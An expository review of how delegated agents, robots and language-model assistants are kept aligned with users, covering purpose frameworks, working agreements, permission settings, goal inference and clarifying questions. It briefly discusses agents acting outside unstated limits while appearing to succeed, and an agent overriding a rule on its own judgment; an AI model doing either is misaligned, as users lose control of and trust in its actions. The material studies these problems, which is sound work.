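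Users may ask the assistant for things that conflict or that nobody could do, such as two meetings in the same hour with the same person. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide which requests to adopt as goals and when to revise an existing commitment. Users can also give it what Myers and Yorke-Smith call advice, meaning guidance and preferences about how to carry out and manage the tasks.

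By 2009 the SRI group had extended the design to an assistant that could also act on its own initiative. A user who delegates a goal has already judged it worth pursuing, but nobody has judged the goals that the assistant forms itself. The group therefore added a layer of reasoning that looks for potentially helpful actions, whether for the user's current task or more generally, and decides whether and when to take them.

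The group also specified that this initiative should be valuable to the user, relevant to the situation and within the assistant's competence. The assistant should anticipate needs but not intrude without good reason, and it should defer to the user. The user should be able to understand and control what it does, and any harm it causes should be small.

The user decides what counts as valuable or harmful here, so the assistant's own calculation that an action would help is not enough. These requirements can also conflict. Checking every guess about the user would soon become a nuisance, but an assistant that rarely interrupts has few chances to find out whether its guesses are right. The requirements are goals for a designer, and an assistant may not be able to meet them all.

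### The purpose framework

The problem is more extreme for robots that learn without an assigned task. An open-ended learning robot explores its surroundings and sets its own goals to pick up skills that may be useful later. Left to itself, it may spend its time on whatever is novel or surprising, and might search someone's bag or break something fragile.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose to guide this exploration with purposes. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's internal version of a purpose is a desire. Designers can build desires in, as needs, and the robot can learn others from its user, as missions. (In this framework, then, a mission is the robot's version of what the user wants, not the common objective itself.)

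Desires are general, so the robot has to turn them into goals that fit its surroundings, and it is free to find these goals for itself. Sorting the fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. The robot is aligned if its desire and the user's purpose pick out the same states of the world, even though the robot and the user perceive that world through different senses. Ideally, each outcome also has the same value for the robot as for the user.

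When Baldassarre and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, they put the phrase "autonomy-alignment problem" in its title. They divide the difficulty into several problems, each of which can go wrong separately:

- **Alignment of purpose and desire.** The robot has to end up wanting what the user wants. A designer can build the desire in, or the robot can infer it from examples or take it from the user's words, but the two may still attach different meanings to the same sentence.
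- **Grounding.** The robot has to work out which states of its present surroundings would satisfy the desire. A robot could correctly understand that it should sort fruit and still mistake a tomato for an apple.
- **Attention and exploration.** The purpose should affect what the robot looks at and practises, so that it learns relevant things sooner.
- **Arbitration.** The robot has to choose between desires when it cannot satisfy them all, for example when its battery is low and there is still fruit to sort.
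- **Several robots.** When robots work together on one purpose, each may need a different mission that covers part of it.

Their discussion of arbitration resembles the earlier distinction between goals and mission priorities. If safety matters more when children are in the room, they would raise the priority of the safety need and leave the other desires unchanged. A task can then become less urgent without the robot relearning what counts as doing it well.

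An imagined household robot shows how hard it is to state a purpose completely. The robot has built-in needs to see people smile and to recharge when its battery is low. Its user gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day. It does, but it also keeps visiting at night, when they are asleep, because nothing in the purpose discourages it.

The user then adds two more purposes. Recharging at night earns the robot up to 1 point, and visiting someone at night loses it 10, so doing both in one night now scores at most −9. The user had always wanted people left to sleep, but didn't think to say so until the robot woke them. A stated intent also leaves out things the user wants but hasn't thought to say, and an agent with more freedom to choose its sub-goals has more ways to act against them.

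### Turning a request into goals

One way to narrow the gap is to have the robot ask questions first. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) describe a system, built around the purpose framework, that uses language models to translate the user's request. One model restates the request and asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood. A second turns the agreed purpose into a list of desired end-states, each with a weight. A third writes a formula for each end-state, called a drive, which measures how far the robot is from reaching it.

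Suppose the red apple belongs on the right side of the table, where positions are above 0.5. The drive is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position. At 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it is zero once the apple is on the right. The user specifies only this result, and the robot learns whatever actions reduce the drive.

The researchers tested the first stage with 45 vague requests, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table." They scored each interpretation by how closely its meaning matched an ideal description they had written, with 1 for identical meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the model a picture of the desired result helped, but letting it talk to the user helped more. Adding pictures to the conversation made little difference to the final score but cut the average number of rounds from 4.5 to 3. Some conversations without pictures took as many as 11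 rounds.

Some purposes were still unclear after a conversation, and the researchers blamed this for the system's failure to produce valid drives in 6 of 15 cases when the task was to stack cylinders by size. They also noticed that an ambiguous purpose often gave different drives each time they ran the translation, while a clear one gave essentially the same drives. They suggest using this variation to decide when to ask the user another question. This seems promising because an agent could check its interpretation this way before it moved anything.

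The weights are less convincing as a record of what the user cares about. They are supposed to express each end-state's importance, but in the apple task they also set the order of work. Placing the red apple has a weight of 0.4 and placing the green one has a weight of 0.8, only because the green apple comes second. If the robot had time for just one apple, those weights would give it a preference the user never expressed.

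The full system worked well on a robot in a simple task, which was to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. But Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues concentrate the conversation at the start and leave alignment that adapts over longer use to future work. In the search at sea, a few rounds of questions before take-off could establish that the coordinator wants the crew found before nightfall, but not that a ship would arrive an hour later and make the agent's relay unnecessary.

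## The view that users should set the terms of delegation in advance

The third view requires less agreement about goals than the other two. Once the user and the agent have settled what the agent may do and when it has to ask, each can pursue its own current goal, as long as the agent keeps to those terms. The user doesn't have to follow the agent's reasoning, and the agent doesn't have to work out what the user would want in situations the terms cover.

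Air traffic controllers have worked this way for decades. Neighbouring control centres sign a letter of agreement that fixes, for example, where and at what height one centre hands aircraft over to the other. A letter from 1990 covers the border between the Los Angeles centre and the approach controllers at Tijuana. Neither side needs to know how the other plans to handle its own traffic, because both know where and at what height to expect aircraft. If an aircraft can't meet the terms, the controllers call each other. Working agreements, which some researchers call work agreements, apply the same idea to people and machines.

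### The IMPACT task manager

One of the best-developed examples is IMPACT, a prototype control station built for the U.S. military. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how one person uses it to defend a base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The operator calls a play, such as watching a building from the air. One program then recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

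Plays take care of the vehicles, but the operator still has to keep up with everything else, such as incoming messages and decisions about which play to call next. IMPACT's designers gave this job to a second agent, the task manager, which works in three stages:

1. **Generating tasks.** The task manager reads the station's chat messages and creates a task when it recognises wording that calls for one. The designers also wanted it to learn from the operator. When the operator starts a task by hand, the software can treat the situation at that moment as an example of when the task is needed. If the operator corrects a task that it created by mistake, it can learn from that too.
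2. **Assigning them.** Each task goes to a person, to a software assistant, or to both. The task manager can split the work because it stores a task as a set of subtasks and methods. It also collects data on how people and programs have performed, which it can use to predict who will do a task well.
3. **Carrying them out.** For some tasks, software guides the operator through the steps. For others, it does the work itself.

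In 2016 the task manager was a working prototype with only some of these functions.

The working agreement governs the second stage. Users set out in the agreement how much authority the task manager has to assign work. They might let the task manager assign routine route checks to software without asking, but keep any task involving an intruder for themselves. They can also change a single assignment by hand, and a separate override lets them take full control regardless of the agreement.

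IMPACT's designers argue that such agreements are useful whenever two parties have to cooperate but make decisions with different kinds of models. The task manager has algorithms, sensor data and performance records, while the operator has experience and often knows things that nobody has entered into the system. Neither can easily inspect or correct the other's model.

Suppose an operator sees from the records that software answers a certain kind of message faster than they do, but knows that one sender is new to the job and needs to talk things through with a person. Teaching the software about this sender's state of mind would be difficult, but the operator can add a rule that a person answers those messages. The rule sends them to the right place even though the software's model of the situation still differs from the operator's.

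The designers also believed that operators would trust the task manager more if they could predict what it would do from rules they had set. This is plausible, but the designers presented it as a hypothesis to test.

Frost and colleagues report a test of a later task manager screen for IMPACT with 24 participants, half working with a human teammate and half with a software one. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave the screen an average of 4.46 for how it prioritised tasks and 4.42 for how clear it made the next steps. These ratings don't measure whether agreed rules improved the defence of the base. The complaints are more informative. Participants wanted to see at a glance who had which task and how far it had got, which the original screen showed only through the style of a circle around each icon and a pop-up window. The redesigned screen sorts tasks into columns by who is responsible.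 A user who can't see how the work is currently divided will have trouble telling whether an agent is keeping to the agreement.

### Rules that permit, forbid and oblige

A program can enforce an agreement only if someone writes it in a form the program can check. KAoS, a system for governing software agents and robots, expresses such agreements as policies. A policy is a precise constraint on an action that a particular agent might take in a particular situation.

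KAoS has two types of policy. An authorisation permits or forbids an action, while an obligation requires one or waives a requirement that would otherwise apply. The difference matters because an agent can fail its user without doing anything forbidden. For example, if the agent at sea may use a drone as a relay but is not required to report a failing link, it can follow every rule while the coordinator loses the pictures.

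Someone in authority can impose policies and lift them as the work goes on, or the parties can agree to be bound by a set of policies for a fixed period. The second arrangement is closer to a letter of agreement, though with today's agents the user usually writes the terms for both parties.

### An agreement for the search at sea

Before take-off, the rescue coordinator might set these five rules for the agent:

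| Subject | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | The agent may reroute drones within sector A without asking. | Permission |
| Batteries | The agent must send a drone home when its charge falls to what the flight needs, plus a tenth. | Obligation |
| Relays | If the agent predicts that a radio link will fail within ten minutes, it must propose a relay. If the coordinator doesn't answer within a minute, it may move one drone. | Obligation, then permission |
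| Helicopter | The agent must not let a drone enter the helicopter's route. | Prohibition |
| Shared computer | The agent must not start a program that would slow the analysis of the drones' pictures, unless the coordinator approves. | Prohibition |

An hour into the search, the agent predicts that a link will fail in eight minutes. It proposes a relay, but the coordinator is on the phone and doesn't answer. After a minute the agent moves one drone, and the pictures keep arriving. Throughout, the coordinator's goal is to search sector A, while the agent's is to protect the link. The coordinator had already decided what should happen in this situation, so they don't need to reconcile the two goals.

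The rule also gives the coordinator a minute to refuse, for instance because a ship with a powerful radio is about to arrive. But like any rule that treats silence as consent, it can go wrong when the person is too busy to answer. A coordinator who knows about the ship but doesn't reply in time will needlessly lose a drone from the search.

A more complete agreement could reduce it. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, set out to find the smallest set of concepts that can express such agreements flexibly enough for disaster response. They settled on six, which we can apply to the first half of the relay rule:

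- The debtor is the party that owes something, here the agent.
- The creditor is the party to whom it is owed, here the coordinator.
- The antecedent is the condition that triggers the duty, here a link that is about to fail.
- The consequent is what the debtor then has to do, here propose a relay.
- The lifespan is how long the agreement lasts.
- Acceptance records whether the parties have agreed to it.

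The rule in the table has no lifespan. If the coordinator had set it to expire when a ship with a radio reached the sector, and someone had told the agent about the ship, the agent would have left the drone where it was. Giving a rule a lifespan also helps keep an agent from acting on outdated instructions.

Now suppose that at dusk one drone's camera picks up a life raft with people in it. The drone's charge has just fallen to the limit, and the nearest other drone is six minutes away. The battery rule requires the agent to send the drone home at once, but the raft may then drift out of sight before the second drone arrives. The coordinator would gladly lose a drone to keep the raft in view, but wrote the rule for ordinary flights, where losing a drone has no benefit.

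If the coordinator is watching the screen, they can suspend the rule in seconds. If not, the agent will do the wrong thing by following the agreement. Letting it break the rule whenever it judges that best would save the raft here, but would take away the predictability that made the agreement worth having.

### Tests in disaster response and at sea

Experts in the field generally favour working agreements. The personal essay *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming* reports that HFM-247, a NATO research group of twenty scientists from seven nations, named them among the basic solutions for teams of people and autonomous systems, along with managed dialogue and explicit communication of intent. The group wanted "flexible, adjustable and trustworthy automation operated under user sovereignty." This recommendation is the specialists' considered judgment about what designers should build,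 but evidence that it works has to come from trials.

Mioch and colleagues built their framework into the system of TRADR, a European project on robots that assist rescue teams after disasters. Team members have to shift tasks among themselves as conditions change, while respecting values such as safety, health and privacy. In the tests, the robot adapted its behaviour as the researchers had intended, and they refined the framework afterwards. So a robot can follow agreements written in this form. But the tests were meant to assess the framework's expressiveness, so they don't show whether a rescue team does better with such agreements than without them.

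*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a 2021 thesis, considers a change in the weather that threatens a firefighter's safety. Its agreements between the firefighter, a team leader and a software agent specify whom the agent should involve, what kind of notification it should send, and whether a robot should take over the firefighter's task. Eleven researchers and thirteen professional firefighters contributed to the work, which simulated the exchange of tasks and information in software. An agreement with three parties also has to settle whom the agent should turn to when the first person doesn't answer, which the five rules at sea leave out.

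In the most recent work, *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared two ways of dividing naval surveillance between an operator and the automation of a fleet of uncrewed boats.

In task delegation, the automation proposes tasks and the operator chooses one. If the operator doesn't choose within a set time, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal. In goal delegation, the operator gives the automation goals. The automation works out possible tasks, ranks them, starts on the best one and informs the operator, who can step in only after the task has begun. Goal delegation therefore resembles the view that a user should state an intent and leave the method to the agent.

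The researchers built a screen for each arrangement and showed both to two experts in naval operations, using a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts had no clear preference. Each arrangement had strengths in different situations, so the researchers combined them in a third pattern and evaluated it with two more experts.

In the mixed pattern, the automation collects, filters and interprets the sensor data and gives its reasons, but the operator can still call up the unfiltered data. The automation also ranks possible actions, which the operator can overrule by creating others. For routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, the automation acts first and reports afterwards. The operator must approve actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict. The crew can choose these settings before the mission, and can lock critical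 tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission.

This is effectively a working agreement, and it fits the relay problem well. How much freedom an agent should have depends on the action, so a single setting for the whole mission will be too loose for some actions and too strict for others.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Only four experts took part, and van Tuijn and colleagues write that they have not yet fully evaluated their claims for the mixed pattern. They also list drawbacks, including that operators may lose track of who is in control when the settings vary. This drawback deserves a separate test, because the crew at Nagoya knew which mode their aircraft was in and still misjudged what the automation was doing.

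The interaction that van Tuijn and colleagues propose for critical actions weakens the design's main safeguard, because the system can act either after the operator approves or after a visible countdown runs out. An overwhelmed operator could therefore in effect approve an escalation by doing nothing, and operators are most likely to be overwhelmed during an acute threat. Silence might reasonably count as consent for a relay drone, but it would be safer for the system to wait for approval before an action that could start a fight at sea.

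Trials in real working conditions are rare in this field. *Behavioral Contracts* cites a 2022 review of 76 experiments on teams of people and autonomous systems, all of which used simulations. It also cites a finding from the same year that stating goals explicitly did more to build a common understanding in teams of people and agents than in all-human teams, where people pick up much of it through ordinary contact. The essay treats this finding as the empirical case for written agreements. But the finding concerns goals, so it supports a clear statement of intent at least as well as a list of rules.

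### Permission settings for language-model agents

People who use agents built on language models now routinely write working agreements, though they rarely call them that. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, users can sort actions into those the agent may take without asking, those it must ask about and those it may not take. A ban overrides a permission. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets users set which files it can change and when it must stop for approval. Both tools' settings closely resemble the authorisations in KAoS.

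Users also leave written instructions, often in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. For the earlier request to "organise the conference", a user could write, "Get three quotes before you choose a caterer, and tell me every evening what you have booked." These instructions impose obligations, which permission lists handle poorly because blocking an action is much easier than forcing an agent to take one.

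Settings bind the agent more firmly than written instructions do. When a user bans payments in the settings, the software around the model can block any payment the model attempts. When the user instead writes "don't pay for anything without asking me" in the instructions, the result depends on whether the model interprets the sentence correctly and still follows it several hours later. Settings are therefore the better choice for anything the user could not undo, while written instructions work better for requirements that are hard to define as a list of actions, such as "be polite to the speakers."

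A setting that requires approval protects users only if they read each request before agreeing to it. It also does little to limit the purpose of an action. For example, a user who lets the conference agent send emails has allowed it both to confirm a speaker and to cancel one.

The user is also not the only one who sets terms. *Behavioral Contracts* compares working agreements with the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. It describes Anthropic's 2026 document as putting the company's own rules first, then those of businesses that build products on the model, and then the user's preferences. Businesses and users can adjust some default behaviours within limits, but a few prohibitions are absolute. OpenAI's document has a similar order, with rules for the platform above those of developers and users.

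The essay is right that this has the form of a working agreement, with authority and limits set in advance, but the parties are different. IMPACT's operators wrote the rules for their own task manager, whereas the user of a commercial agent sets only the terms that two other parties have left open.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this view is that people have to write the rules before they know what will happen. The battery rule at sea was sensible when the coordinator wrote it, but it was wrong once a drone had found the raft.

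*Behavioral Contracts* answers that agreements should be narrow. It compares a good one to a cockpit checklist, which covers one type of aircraft in one phase of flight and leaves the rest to the pilot's judgement. It supports this with results from logic, including Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. It concludes that rules for AI can succeed if they are written for one user and one type of work, but that universal rules must fail.

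The argument from Rice's theorem is fairly weak. The theorem limits what anyone can verify about programs in general, but it doesn't show that a broad rule will give bad results, and confining an agent to one workplace doesn't by itself make its behaviour easy to verify. The practical argument is better, because someone who writes rules for a single search has fewer situations to foresee than someone who writes them for every use of a drone. But the five rules at sea failed even though they were about as narrow as rules can be.

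Another answer is to add a rule that the agent should ask when no other rule applies. This covers gaps in the rules, such as a fishing boat that offers to help, as long as somebody is there to answer. It wouldn't have helped with the raft, because a rule did apply. To notice that following that rule defeated the purpose of the search, the agent would have had to know the purpose.

This is a good reason to write the intent into the agreement, as commanders do when they give a mission and its limits in the same order. The agent could then check each rule against the intent and alert someone when they conflict. The coordinator would still have to say what the agent should do if nobody responds. A common fallback is to choose whatever the user can reverse later, but the drone over the raft has no reversible option, because the raft may be lost if the drone leaves and the drone will end up in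 the sea if it stays.

Users can also revise an agreement as they go, but a surprise tends to require a new rule just when the user has the least attention to spare. In quieter periods, users may instead let the rules slacken. *Behavioral Contracts* applies the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift towards danger as people look for ways to save effort. A user whose agent has been right fifty times may stop checking its work and start approving requests without reading them. The written agreement stays the same while the user and the agent work under a looser one. Locking the critical settings, as in the naval design, prevents some of this but makes a bad setting harder to correct mid-mission.

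Air traffic controllers can refine their rules through repeated use, which many users of agents can't do. Aircraft cross the same border every day, so the centres on either side have years to find and fix gaps in their letter of agreement. Someone who has an agent file the same expenses every month can improve the rules in the same way. But a rescue coordinator may use a set of rules for only one night, and discover its mistakes while a crew is still in the water.

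## Whether an agent can know what its user understands and wants

An agent that follows a working agreement doesn't need to know much about its user. If an agent has to share the user's current goal, or choose its own steps to serve the user's intent, it has to keep track of what the user thinks is happening and what matters most to them at the moment. It can infer this from what the user does, or it can ask.

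### Inferring a task from a pilot's actions

Cockpit designers have worked for decades on inferring what users want. One of the largest projects was the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million U.S. Army programme to build an assistant for the crew of an attack helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how the assistant kept track of what its crew was doing.

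Before take-off, the assistant received the mission plan as a network of tasks, with conditions that marked when each one started and finished. During the flight, a component called the crew intent estimator compared the pilots' actions and outside events with this plan. If the actions fitted a different task better, the estimator revised its list of what the crew were doing, and the cockpit displays changed to match. For example, the helicopter's sensors could not detect rifle fire, but the estimator could infer that the pilots had met an enemy if they suddenly swerved, swung their weapons round and got on the radio.

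Four small buttons on each pilot's panel showed these inferences: the current phase of the mission, each pilot's most important task, and the assistant's own most important task. A pilot could press a button to correct a mistake.

Eight pilots tried the assistant in a simulator in 1998. The intent estimator covered only one task, reacting to unexpected enemy contact. The pilots said it "frequently" recognised this task when it should have (4.15 on a scale of 1 to 5). They said it raised false alarms, when they had meant to fly on past the threat, between "seldom" and "now and then" (2.40). They still found the buttons useful, and all eight left the automatic display changes switched on for their full missions. Their workload ratings fell from 57 points to 46, but that was an effect of the whole assistant, of which the estimator was a small part.

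Miller suggests that the pilots may have put up with the mistakes because the assistant was predictable and they could see what it had inferred. Helicopter crews' intentions are also unusually easy to infer, because crews train in set procedures and fly to a plan. An agent helping someone organise a conference has no such procedures or plan to compare their actions with.

### Bayesian goal inference

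A more general method is to treat the user's goal as an unknown and update the probability of each possible goal as the user acts. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × P(o | g)

Here g is a possible goal and o is what the agent has observed the user do. P(g) is the probability of the goal before the observation, and P(o | g) is how likely the observation would be if the user had that goal. The agent multiplies the two for every goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

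Suppose the agent at sea thinks there is an 80% chance that the rescue coordinator still wants to cover sector A evenly, and a 20% chance that they now want to concentrate on its eastern edge. The coordinator then sends a drone east. If such an order has a probability of 0.1 under the first goal and 0.6 under the second, multiplying these by the agent's initial probabilities gives 0.08 and 0.12, so the probability of the eastern goal rises to 60%. A second such order would raise it to 90%.

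Estimating P(o | g) is the difficult part because people often plan badly. If the agent assumes that people always act efficiently, it will treat a mistake as evidence of a different goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) deals with this by modelling a person who plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. Its program keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the guesses that fit.

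In one puzzle, a character wants a blue gem that lies behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needs two more keys first, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the character wants the blue gem. This ability is valuable in an assistant, since users need the most help when their plans are failing. The program was accurate on many kinds of puzzle, often with far less computing than an established method.

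However, the program chooses from a list of possible goals that someone has to supply. If the coordinator's real goal is missing from the list, the program will still divide all the probability among the wrong goals. The model also assumes that the person plans from the true state of the world, so it would have trouble distinguishing a coordinator who wants something new from one who hasn't heard that a ship is coming.

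### Inferring workload and forgotten tasks

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich built a helicopter assistant that estimates how busy the pilots are and what they have forgotten. Brand and Schulte (2021) tested it on missions in which the crew also direct several drones (*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*).

The assistant works out what a pilot is doing from control inputs, speech and gaze. It compares this with a detailed plan of the mission to find overdue tasks. For each task, it also stores eight numbers describing its demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech and the hands. It lays out the coming tasks on a timeline and combines their demands to predict when the pilot will have too much to do.

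The assistant then gives only as much help as the crew need. If they have neglected a task but have time for it, the assistant points it out. If they are too busy, it simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution they can accept by pressing one button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't manage it and failure would have very serious consequences.

In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with the difficult take-off and had not finished the checklist that switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The assistant detected that the pilot was overloaded and completed the checklist. The pilot rated the assistant's support 6 out of 7.

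The researchers went through 45 such interventions with the pilots. The pilots found 87% of them useful and felt supported in 84%, but they clearly understood which kind of help they were getting in only 78%. Several times the assistant prevented the loss of the helicopter. In one clear case of a machine correctly identifying what its user needed, it lowered the forgotten landing gear at the last moment. The trial had few pilots and no comparison flights without the assistant, so we can't tell from it how much safer the assistant makes a crew.

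The assistant could identify the omission because it had a plan that included the landing. Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, warn that unexpected events can make such a plan useless, leaving the assistant unable to help. They propose inferring the pilot's current intent instead, using planning methods that allow for uncertainty, but in 2023 they had not yet built the system.

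### Operationalized intent

An agent may know what its user is doing but not how the user wants it done. A drone pilot following a car might care most about saving fuel, or about being able to turn quickly. Schneider's dissertation *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, 2020) proposes a way to record such preferences.

Operationalized intent has two parts. The first is a list of quality goals ranked by current importance, such as "maximize time on station", which favours saving fuel, and "maximize maneuverability", which favours speed. The second is a list of constraints, each marked as in force or not. The operator can override soft constraints but not hard ones. The ranking serves as a written record of mission priorities that several agents can use at once.

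Schneider tested the ranking with seven experienced drone operators, who each flew three simulated missions. The missions included surprises such as a sudden airspace restriction, a broken generator and a target driving away. Schneider paused each mission five to seven times and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals.

Schneider compared rankings by calculating their divergence. For nine goals, this is the total number of places the goals have moved, divided by 40. Identical rankings score 0, the most different score 1, and random ones average about two thirds. Swapping only the first and last goals moves each of them eight places, so the divergence is 16/40, or 0.4.

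The operators' priorities changed considerably during every mission and differed between operators. At the same point in a mission, the operators agreed more than chance would predict, but their divergence was still significantly above 0.4 at 12 of the 19 points compared. An agent therefore can't rely on one standard set of priorities for all drone operators.

Schneider then trained a program to estimate the rankings from flight data and the operators' use of the controls. On five mission runs held back for testing, its median divergence from the operators' own rankings was between 0.4 and 0.45. The operators' rankings differed from one another by about as much. This result is respectable for a first attempt but not close enough to rely on.

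The program missed the change in priorities when an operator lost contact with the aircraft, because nobody had included the state of the link in its data. It also missed the change after a generator failure, although its data included the failure. In another part of the same mission, it took more than five minutes to bring its divergence down from 0.45 to 0.2.

Schneider compared five versions of the program. The best one also used the operator's identity and the goal they currently ranked first. Its advantage appeared only when Schneider followed the estimates throughout the missions, not at the moments when the operators had given their rankings. Even so, the result suggests that one short answer from the user can add information that a large amount of flight data doesn't contain. Schneider did not test the constraints, or whether agents that used the estimated rankings would work better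 with their operators.

### Sub-goals the user takes for granted

Some of what users want never shows in their actions or instructions, because they assume it will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method for finding these implicit sub-goals.

In one example, a tourist asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist wants to see the river and the city centre on the way, but doesn't say so because they don't know about the metro and think every route crosses the river and goes through the centre on foot. The agent sends them by metro, so they miss both.

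The same could happen at sea. Suppose the coordinator asks for another drone over sector A, thinking that closed airspace will force it to fly along the coast, where it can film the beaches. The agent has data showing that the airspace has reopened, so it sends the drone straight to sector A, and nobody checks the beaches.

Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. They assume that implicit sub-goals are bottlenecks in the user's model of the task, though not necessarily in the agent's. Their method works as follows:

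1. Collect the models of the task that the user might have in mind, and find the bottlenecks in each.
2. Check whether the agent can pass through all of these states on the way to the goal. If so, it can do that and doesn't need to ask anything.
3. If not, ask about the states that the agent can't reach at all.
4. If the remaining states still can't all fit into one plan, choose the questions that are expected to settle the matter soonest.

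Tulli and colleagues prove that this order gives the lowest expected number of questions. In a simulated maze with 64 states, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. In smaller worlds with 16 states, the method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. In a 64-state world of four connected rooms, both approaches took 3.2.

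Users also seem to prefer being asked fewer questions. In a study with 54 people, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question over one that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions in the museum scenario.

The method depends on users who answer truthfully and always recognise what they want. It is also slow, taking more than five minutes to prepare for a 64-state world, and a real search has far more states. But it usefully directs the agent to look for misunderstandings where its own plan skips something the user probably considers unavoidable.

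### When asking pays

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Using the invented numbers from before, moving one drone to relay gives a 42.75% chance of success whether or not a ship is there, while leaving all four searching gives 35% without a ship and 47.5% with one.

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.4 chance that the ship is there. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to use a drone as a relay. If it asks and the coordinator says there is no ship, it does the same thing, so the chance of success doesn't change. If the coordinator says the ship is there, the agent leaves all four drones searching, and the chance of success is 0.0475 higher. Asking therefore adds 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.019 to the chance of success on average. It is worthwhile if the delay and the interruption together reduce the chance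 of success by less than 0.019.

The gain depends on how sure the agent already is:

| Chance that the ship is there | Best choice without asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Relay | 0.002 |
| 0.40 | Relay | 0.019 |
| 0.62 | Either | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | All four search | 0.008 |

Asking is most useful at 0.62, where the two choices are equally good. At 0.05 or 0.90, the agent should usually go ahead without asking.

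The calculation also assumes that the coordinator answers promptly and correctly. If there is only a 50% chance that they reply in time, the gain at 0.4 falls to 0.0095. If they always reply in time but are wrong one time in ten, it falls to about 0.012. And if every minute of waiting lowers the chance of success by 0.005, the agent can wait just under four minutes before the delay cancels the gain.

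### How well language-model agents ask

Agents built on language models can phrase almost any question, so the main difficulty is recognising which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. In each, a simulated person held facts missing from the agent's records.

The researchers used an optimisation program to calculate how much each fact mattered. The program looks for the plan that does best in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. The loss that remains is due to not knowing the fact. Unlike the relay calculation, this method doesn't require probability estimates. If one plan is best in both cases, the loss is zero and there is no reason to ask.

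Many of the important facts were paired with another that sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline mattered, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not. An agent that was thinking about its plan would ask about the first vehicle but not the second.

The four models tested were poor at this. When they had to ask for the missing facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start. The three models that regularly asked questions found 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, only slightly better than asking at random. On most of the larger tasks, this small advantage disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked roughly 11 questions per task on these larger tasks and still learned only 37% of the important facts.

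The test was harder than many real conversations because the simulated person answered only questions about a specific object. "Any other constraints?" got no useful reply, whereas a real coordinator might well answer by mentioning the ship.

In other ways, real people are less helpful than simulated users. When 19 people played the same role and the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact only 7% of the time, so tests that rely on such users can make agents look better at recovering from mistakes than they are.

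Agents also often fail to ask at all. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Over 20,160 runs, it made a task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous or left them out. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions and 12.5% of the time with the goal missing. The lower figure counts agents that stopped to ask as failures, because nobody answered them.

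The results for missing constraints are more worrying. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke an unstated rule in every task they finished. They couldn't have known the rules without asking, and they rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every question the agents asked had led to complete information, the success rate would have risen from zero to only 3.2%, compared with 36.6% for tasks with a missing goal. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint gives an agent no reason to stop, so it can carry on and appear to succeed.

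Simply telling agents to ask more questions is unlikely to solve this. In a study of software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more. Answering the extra questions took up users' time and filled the agent's context with details it couldn't use.

### Following changed priorities

An agent that understood its user at the start can still be slow to adapt when the user changes their mind. Most tests of language-model agents have kept the user's goals fixed. One exception is *AgentChangeBench* (2025), which measures how many conversation turns an agent takes to acknowledge a new goal and act on it.

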